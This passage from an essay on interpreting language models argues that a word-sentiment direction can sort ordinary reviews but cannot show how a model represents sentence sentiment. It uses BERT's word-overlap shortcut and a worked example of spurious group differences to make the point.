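where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. If half of all sentences are positive, and word sentiment agrees with sentence sentiment in 90 per cent of them, knowing the word sentiment removes 0.53 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. In a crossed dataset, where the two agree half the time, it removes none. So whether a direction for word sentiment carries information about sentence sentiment depends on the texts as well as on the model.

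Later stages of visual processing in the brain combine patterns into objects, and later layers of a language model may likewise combine "not" with "bad". A direction for word sentiment could therefore be a real intermediate step in the model's processing.

Yetman also argues that robustness is always relative to a task and an environment. For a driver who never leaves the highways, a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is as good as a perfect one. The language model BERT often classified one sentence as following from another when the two shared the same words. This rule worked on common datasets but failed on one that other researchers had designed to break it. The rule may be enough to explain BERT's success on the common datasets, but it doesn't support the claim that BERT understands entailment.

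A direction for word sentiment may be good enough for sorting ordinary film reviews, after checking on a sample how often the words and the verdict disagree. It is not enough to show how a model represents the sentiment of a sentence, because the cases that would test that claim are the ones where the sentence's sentiment differs from that of its words.

A detector of word sentiment is riskier to use for comparing groups than for sorting single reviews. Suppose two groups of reviewers are each positive 70 per cent of the time, but the second uses more irony and understatement. Words and verdict disagree in 5 per cent of the first group's reviews and 20 per cent of the second's. A perfect detector of word sentiment would label 68 per cent of the first group's reviews positive and 62 per cent of the second's. It would classify most of the reviews correctly but still show a difference in opinion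 that doesn't exist.
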